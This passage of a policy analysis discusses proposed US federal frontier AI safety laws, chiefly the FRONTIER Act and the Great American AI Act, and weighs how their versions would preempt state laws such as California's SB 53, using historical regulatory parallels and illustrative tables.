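### The case for starting now

Bullock argues that Congress should pass a law creating an AI agency before an emergency, because the agency would need far longer than a few months to build up expertise. AI may cause extremely serious national security problems within ten years, Bullock warns, and possibly within two. Complex rules might then be necessary, and only the federal government has the staff, money and legal authority to write and run them.

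Even a limited law would produce expertise and data that a later law could use. The agency's staff would have read dozens of safety frameworks and would know where companies tend to be vague. Incident reports would show which failures are common. Yearly audits would give firms a reason to train auditors, so a later Congress could require stricter audits without waiting for a workforce to develop. King adds that lawmakers could replace the FRONTIER Act's figures for model size and training cost without changing the system of verifiers.

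State laws are a poor substitute for this kind of capacity. The Illinois law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed audit rules, so audits will have to rely on the law's general phrases. New York's RAISE Act gives the state's Department of Financial Services some rulemaking power, but Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could supervise California software companies as closely as the Commerce Department could.

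The government would still act without a statute. The June order against Anthropic showed how officials deal with a dangerous model when they have no suitable law, and Bullock expects more such case-by-case decisions on doubtful legal authority. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment supports the FRONTIER Act partly because outside evaluation would build capacity "beyond exec branch scrambles".

But the capacity argument depends on money. The July bill authorizes no funding for the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and an office without experts would collect reports that nobody had time to study. Bullock also concedes that the Commerce Department might not make the work a priority, because Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical about AI safety. The reply is that the legal powers would be ready for officials who later wanted to use them.

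### How a first law could become the last

Congress finds it hard to pass any AI law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Supporters of a partial plan see this as a reason to take what can pass. It is also a reason to be careful about the plan's terms, because Congress may find the law just as hard to amend.

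A weak law could make a stronger one more likely by giving legislators evidence. It could also make one less likely, because legislators could say they had dealt with the problem and companies would defend rules they had adapted to. The table uses invented numbers to show how much this matters. In it, a weak law cuts the yearly risk of a catastrophe by 20 percent and a strong one cuts it by 50 percent. Without a weak law, Congress has a 25 percent chance each year of passing the strong one.

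| What Congress does first | Yearly chance of a strong law | Average cut in risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Passes nothing | 25% | 36% |
| Passes a weak law that provides useful evidence | 35% | 45% |
| Passes a weak law that changes nothing else | 25% | 42% |
| Passes a weak law that reduces the pressure to act | 10% | 32% |

On these assumptions, the weak law is worth passing unless it lowers the yearly chance of passing a strong law from 25 percent to below about 14 percent. Nobody can measure that effect in advance, but a bill's wording influences it.

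A law can become stronger in three ways: Congress can amend it, the agency can write stricter rules, or states can add duties of their own. The July bill restricts the last two. Lori Trahan's office describes the Under Secretary's rulemaking authority as "narrow", and officials could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. States could not add duties on the subjects the bill covers.

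### The June draft's block on state laws

The first attempts to stop states from regulating AI offered little in return. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December Congress left a similar provision out of the annual defense bill. Representative Jay Obernolte, who had supported the moratorium, then spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Lori Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced Mythos. The resulting Great American AI Act combined a federal safety regime with a limit on state AI regulation.

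The June draft would have overridden, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It defined development to include setting training goals, training, fine-tuning, and deciding before release whether a model was safe enough. States could still have regulated how people used a model after release.

Some commentators thought this would affect only the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock disagreed, because courts often look at what a law makes a company do, not only at its stated subject. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), for example, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling certain pork. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses.

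A court could reason the same way about AI. Idaho's chatbot child-safety law applies to companies that operate chatbots, but some of them may be able to comply only by changing how they train a model. Bullock thought the draft might displace laws like Idaho's and would almost certainly displace a Texas ban on developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material.

More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a bipartisan letter against the preemption provision, according to King. In Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, a coalition of more than 130 organizations, including unions, child safety groups and musicians' associations, asked congressional leaders to reject the whole draft. The signatories argued that development and deployment can't be separated in practice, because a company makes a model refuse dangerous requests mainly through training.

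That overstates the point, since companies can also filter a model's answers or restrict who may use it. But the signatories noted that the companies, in their own safety frameworks, treat such filters as a last line of defense. They also noted that industry has already used the argument. When California considered a bill to keep risky chatbots away from children, critics said it would force companies to change how they train and evaluate their models.

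In its letter, the coalition also objected to the cost of lawsuits. A state attorney general with a small budget might drop a good case to avoid years of litigation over whether a law regulates "development", so preemption could block enforcement even where the argument for it would have failed in court.

### The July and November versions

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act replaced the block on development laws with a narrower one. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. It preserves general laws, rules for businesses that deploy AI, protections for minors, and states' rules for their own purchases.

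The July bill's narrower limit on states has no expiry date, so it would stay until Congress removed it. In the June draft, both the limit and the main federal duties would have lapsed after three years, so Congress would have had to decide again by about 2030.

The word "new" is also ambiguous. It could mean that California keeps SB 53 as it is but cannot add to it. However, Trahan's office describes the clause in its summary as "aimed at" SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which suggests that the bill would override them. If so, the three state laws would lose their force on enactment, but large developers would have a year to publish a framework under federal law, so no American law would require one during that year. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes auditing, praised the bill but asked Congress to leave state laws in place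 until federal replacements are ready.

Trahan released a summary of a third version on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that this version changes the clause to "floor preemption", meaning the federal law would override weaker state laws but not more protective ones.

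The table applies the three versions to four possible state laws.

| State law | June draft | July bill | November revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers must report every critical safety incident within 24 hours | Probably displaced for incidents before release | Displaced | Survives |
| The state chooses who audits a frontier developer | Probably displaced | Displaced | Survives if more protective |
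| No company may train a chatbot to have sexual conversations with children | Displaced | Survives | Survives |
| Developers need a state license to release a frontier model | Displaced | Unclear | Survives |

As the last row shows, the July bill might let a state stop a model's release through licensing but not require an incident report a day earlier. A license is much more burdensome than a shorter reporting deadline, but it does not clearly belong to any of the three blocked areas. A developer would argue that the license is blocked because the test behind it is a form of independent verification.

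Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises an unresolved difficulty with a federal floor, which is who decides whether a state law is "more protective." Suppose a state requires reports within 24 hours, but only when someone has been hurt. Its deadline is stricter than the federal 72 hours, but it covers fewer incidents. A court comparing the two laws as a whole could reasonably decide either way.

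A simpler test would keep every state duty that a company can obey while also obeying the federal law. Under it, the developer in the example would report injuries within 24 hours and all other incidents within 72. A draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, takes roughly this approach and would displace state laws only where they conflict with its provisions, according to Reed Smith's *Federal AI activity and the growing tension over state preemption*.

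### How opinions changed

Bullock called the June draft "net-negative as written" and the July bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". His view changed less than these quotations suggest, because the essay that called the draft net-negative also called its safety provisions by far the best federal framework introduced so far. He objected to losing a broad and poorly defined group of state laws in exchange for those provisions. The same essay described swapping the state catastrophic-risk laws for federal equivalents as "a very reasonable compromise", and the July bill comes close to that.

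One of Bullock's earlier concerns still applies. In the essay, Bullock worried most about losing the state laws that legislators would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when the risks may be greater and easier to see. The July bill would still block those laws in its three areas, and would continue to block state laws there after 2029.

The consumer group Public Knowledge shifted further, from opposing the June draft to calling the July bill "the best proposal (so far)", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *ICYMI*. The bill's narrower preemption addressed the group's main concern. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, called the new bill "meaningfully better" but said important issues remained. Trahan's office collected these statements to promote the bill, so they are good evidence that these particular critics changed their minds, but not of opinion in general.

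ARI welcomed the changes in July but still objected that the block on state laws would be permanent as well as immediate. It also feared that courts might apply loose wording to state laws that protect patients and consumers from unsafe AI.

In a September letter, ARI and its allies asked the Senate for a strong federal floor and wrote that "Congress should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". Public Knowledge also signed the letter, so its support for the July bill evidently did not mean it preferred a ceiling.

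### The case for one national rule

A frontier model is the same product in every state. If Illinois requires a change in how a developer trains its models, customers in Texas get the changed model too, though they had no vote in Illinois. The developer could build a separate version for each state, but frontier training runs cost so much that this is rarely practical. King warns that contradictory state laws could even keep a company out of some states.

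Duplicate rules could also waste scarce expertise. Suppose one specialist needs a year to complete an audit, and ten states each require their own audit of the same ten developers. Those audits would occupy 100 specialists for a year, while a single national audit of each developer would occupy ten. There are too few qualified auditors to staff 100 audits at once, and the extra 90 specialists would mostly repeat one another's work.

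The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimated in November 2025 that federal preemption of state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. About $561 billion of that would come from extra tax revenue due to faster adoption of AI. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which states enacted 131.

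These figures are weak evidence about frontier safety laws, because the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general. Only three states have passed laws like SB 53, which bind a handful of developers and can hardly slow AI adoption by ordinary businesses. The 130 organizations also argue that states have deliberately kept their laws alike, and that the feared patchwork has therefore not appeared. The main duties are alike, but definitions and formats still differ.

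States can remove much of the duplication themselves by accepting one another's documents. SB 53 already lets California officials accept reports made under a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least equivalent to the state's. The same approach would work for audits. It would not help with rules that contradict each other, and those are the best candidates for federal preemption.

The White House wants to go further than any of the House sponsors. In November 2025 President Trump wrote that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). An executive order the next month created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and denied some federal broadband money to states whose laws the administration considers "onerous". In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome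 national standard".

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor an agency can cancel a state law on their own. EPIC is right about the president's order, which can only direct officials to sue states and withhold money from them. Jung, who works at the free-market group TechFreedom, also concludes that preempting state laws will require a bipartisan compromise.

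The companies' positions fall between the White House's and the safety groups'. OpenAI's "reverse federalism" is a sensible way to write a first law, but it could work only once if the federal law then barred new state rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ten-year moratorium in a *New York Times* essay in June 2025 but accepted that a federal transparency standard could supersede state laws once it existed. Anthropic's 2026 framework also rules out immunity, so negligence suits under state law would still be possible.

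| Plan | What happens to stronger state safety laws |
|---|---|
| White House recommendations, March 2026 | A single national standard replaces them |
| Great American AI Act, June | Displaced for three years if they regulate development |
| FRONTIER Act, July | New duties barred in three areas, with no end date |
| Senate talks, September | Overridden, to an extent not yet published |
| Senator Blackburn's draft | Survive unless they conflict with federal law |
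| Revised FRONTIER provisions, November | Survive |
| SAFE AI Act, November and December | Survive |
| MONITOR Act, December | Survive |

The floor matters especially for the SAFE AI Act because most of its duties would begin only 18 months after enactment, and California's rules would apply in the meantime.

### What happened after earlier first laws

Legislators seem able to start small and build up, since the RAISE Act followed SB 53, and Illinois's SB 315 then added outside audits. Bullock writes that these laws were always meant as a foundation for later ones.

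The New York step supports the critics, however, because the legislature's original bill was tougher and moved closer to SB 53 before it became law, so California's model weakened the New York law. The Illinois step supports the optimists, but Illinois could add audits only because nothing stopped it from going beyond California's law. If Congress had copied SB 53 into federal law in late 2025 and barred new state duties on the same subjects, Illinois could not have required audits.

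A first law can also be narrowed later, as Colorado's was. In 2024 the state passed a broad AI law aimed mainly at discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with one that mostly requires giving people notice. EPIC said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits were probably not the only cause, because businesses had opposed the original law from the start.

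Congress has strengthened limited federal laws before, but slowly. The 1906 Pure Food and Drug Act did not require companies to show that a medicine was safe before selling it. Congress added that requirement only in 1938, after a toxic medicine had killed more than 100 people. The first federal air pollution law, in 1955, mainly paid for research, and Congress passed a strong one 15 years later.

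The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 is a less encouraging example. It left about 62,000 existing chemicals on the market without requiring tests. In 1991, a court overturned most of the Environmental Protection Agency's asbestos ban because the agency had not met the act's demanding standard. Congress did not overhaul the act's core until 2016. By then, chemical companies also wanted a new federal law, partly because states had begun to write their own.

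An even closer parallel is the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, which regulates commercial email. California had passed a law requiring advertisers to get people's consent before emailing them. Before California's law took effect, the federal act displaced most of it and let advertisers send messages until the recipient objected. Congress has not substantially strengthened the federal act since.

These four cases suggest that state power is valuable even to people who want a national law, because differing state rules give companies a reason to return to Congress. A federal ceiling on state rules removes that reason as soon as it takes effect. But four cases cannot prove a general pattern, and the chemicals law stalled for 40 years even though it left states considerable freedom.

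Refusing a weak federal law also has a drawback, as data privacy shows. Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill* describes a federal privacy standard as "long-elusive" and counts nearly two dozen state laws. People in the other states have no comparable protection. The drawback would be smaller for frontier AI, because people in any state can read a safety framework published under California law. However, only California can punish the company for breaking it.

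### Too weak for some, too strong for others

Some critics would oppose the plans even with a good floor. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". A House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The 130 organizations objected that it would not require any company to build a safe product or keep a dangerous one off the market. The emergency orders in the July bill address part of that objection, but ARI and its allies still want binding standards for every advanced model.

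MIRI, a research institute, wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. On that view, more audits could do harm by making a race that should stop look well supervised. Bullock answers the milder critics by asking what other bill is adequate to the current situation, since most earlier federal proposals did little more than begin a discussion. That question was fair in the summer, but it has less force now that Congress has the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act to consider.

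Critics on the other side fear that a partial plan will expand, as its supporters hope. An office that starts by collecting reports may later seek the power to license models, and companies that accepted a modest law would then face stricter rules. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, warned in March that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge".

Even the July bill's supporters expect different things from it. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation praised its rules as "light-touch", while Bullock wants them to lead to more ambitious regulation. This ambiguity helped to build a coalition, but the outcome would favor Hammond's expectation if the bill sets a ceiling on regulation and Bullock's if it sets a floor.

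This is why the November revision is better policy than the July bill but also harder to pass. Obernolte and the industry stood to gain preemption from the original bargain. A floor instead gives them a federal law on top of the state laws they dislike. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill. Democrats will control the House from January, but a bill still needs 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who wants one national standard. Blackburn's draft suggests that some Republicans could accept a floor.

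If Trahan has to give up the floor to win votes, she could still limit the damage. The block on state laws could cover only subjects that have federal duties, as in July, and end after three years unless Congress renewed it, as in June. It could also start separately for each duty, when companies first have to comply with the federal version. California's reporting rule would then stay in force if the Under Secretary never set up a working system for incident reports.
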